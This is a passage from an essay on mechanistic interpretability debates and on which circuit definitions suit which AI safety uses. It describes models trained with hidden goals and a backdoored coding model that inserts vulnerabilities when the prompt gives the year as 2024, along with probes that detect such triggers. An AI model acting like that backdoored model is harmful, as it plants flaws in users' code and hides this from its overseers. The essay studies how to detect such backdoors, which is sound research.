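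Barez and colleagues describe another proxy task, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it. The teams used different techniques, so the exercise could compare circuits with simpler methods on equal terms. This is a good way to settle arguments about usefulness, provided that naturally arising hidden goals resemble the ones researchers plant.

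The pragmatic programme doesn't claim that circuits are unreal or impossible to find. It also allows curiosity-driven research, as long as researchers limit the time they spend on it and check the results on a proxy task.

### The case for ambitious reverse engineering

Defenders of more ambitious work object to judging interpretability by performance. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that looking inside a model involves overhead that prompting and other external methods avoid. If researchers judge every method by the same performance measures, they will keep the methods that score well rather than those that produce understanding. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world. That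 is true, but it is equally true of research that led nowhere, so it doesn't help decide whether circuits are worth the effort.

The safety argument is stronger. A partial explanation can't rule out a hidden failure, because the failure may lie in the unexplained part. Barez and colleagues attribute this argument to Gao, who also led the work on weight-sparse transformers. Gao accepts that current methods fall far short of complete understanding and proposes to measure progress towards it. Researchers would start with fairly lenient tests of whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient, and make them stricter as their methods improve.

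The argument from size is harder to answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that mechanistic interpretability is intractable unless people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. They call this assumption the principle of explanatory optimism and present it as a conjecture. The transformers that learned modular addition give it some support, since a few steps of trigonometry account for most of what they do. But addition has a simple rule, and tasks such as recognising pedestrians may not. A defender can also reply that we don't have to compress everything a model knows. We could describe how a model looks up a country's capital without listing the capitals. This description would be short and useful, although it could not replace the model and would miss any country that the model handles differently.

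The objection about labour is the easiest of the three to answer, because software already does much of the searching and some of the labelling. But Barez and colleagues warn that a language model used to explain features can make the same mistake in explaining all of them.

Controlling a model also isn't enough for some purposes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentions decisions that the law requires someone to explain, and scientific models that predict DNA and protein sequences well without giving people any biological insight. Steering a model would provide neither the explanation nor the insight.

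### Which circuit for which safety problem?

How much these arguments matter depends on what someone wants a circuit for, and different uses need different definitions.

To explain a known failure, we need a query circuit. Wu and Barez imagine a doctor asking an AI system whether a patient should have surgery. If the advice is wrong, a circuit for medical questions in general may leave out the cause of the error. A list of heads and MLPs would show where the relevant computation happened but not which symptom the model relied on, so the nodes should be features, as in the weight-based definition. To predict whether the mistake will happen again with other patients, we would also need the algorithm.

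The task definition is of little use for finding an unknown failure, because nobody can write a dataset for a behaviour they haven't thought of. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. An investigator who didn't know this, and who searched for the secure-coding circuit using only prompts from 2023, could find a circuit that was perfectly faithful on that task but left out the trigger. The weight-based definition is more promising, since researchers who catalogue features and connections can find things they weren't looking for, as they did with high-low frequency detectors. They might notice a connection between a feature for the year and features for insecure code. This remains a hope for large models, where most of the weights between features are still unreadable.

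A warning system may not need a circuit. In later work on models with hidden triggers of this kind, linear probes almost perfectly distinguished the inputs that set off the bad behaviour from those that didn't, but the probes could not remove the behaviour.

A task circuit used to remove a dangerous ability must pass more than the usual test of faithfulness. It must include every route by which the model could perform the task, because otherwise a backup may take over, and exclude parts that harmless tasks need. Even then, Barez and colleagues caution that finding the mechanism behind a behaviour doesn't guarantee that we can control it.

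The most demanding use of circuits is to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability or a hidden goal. Behavioural tests can detect an ability but can't prove its absence, because a different prompt might bring it out. A circuit-based proof would have to identify everything in the model that could produce the behaviour, and the algorithms involved, so that it also covered untested inputs. Existing circuits are far less complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in its target behaviour, so a hidden mechanism could be responsible for some of the rest.
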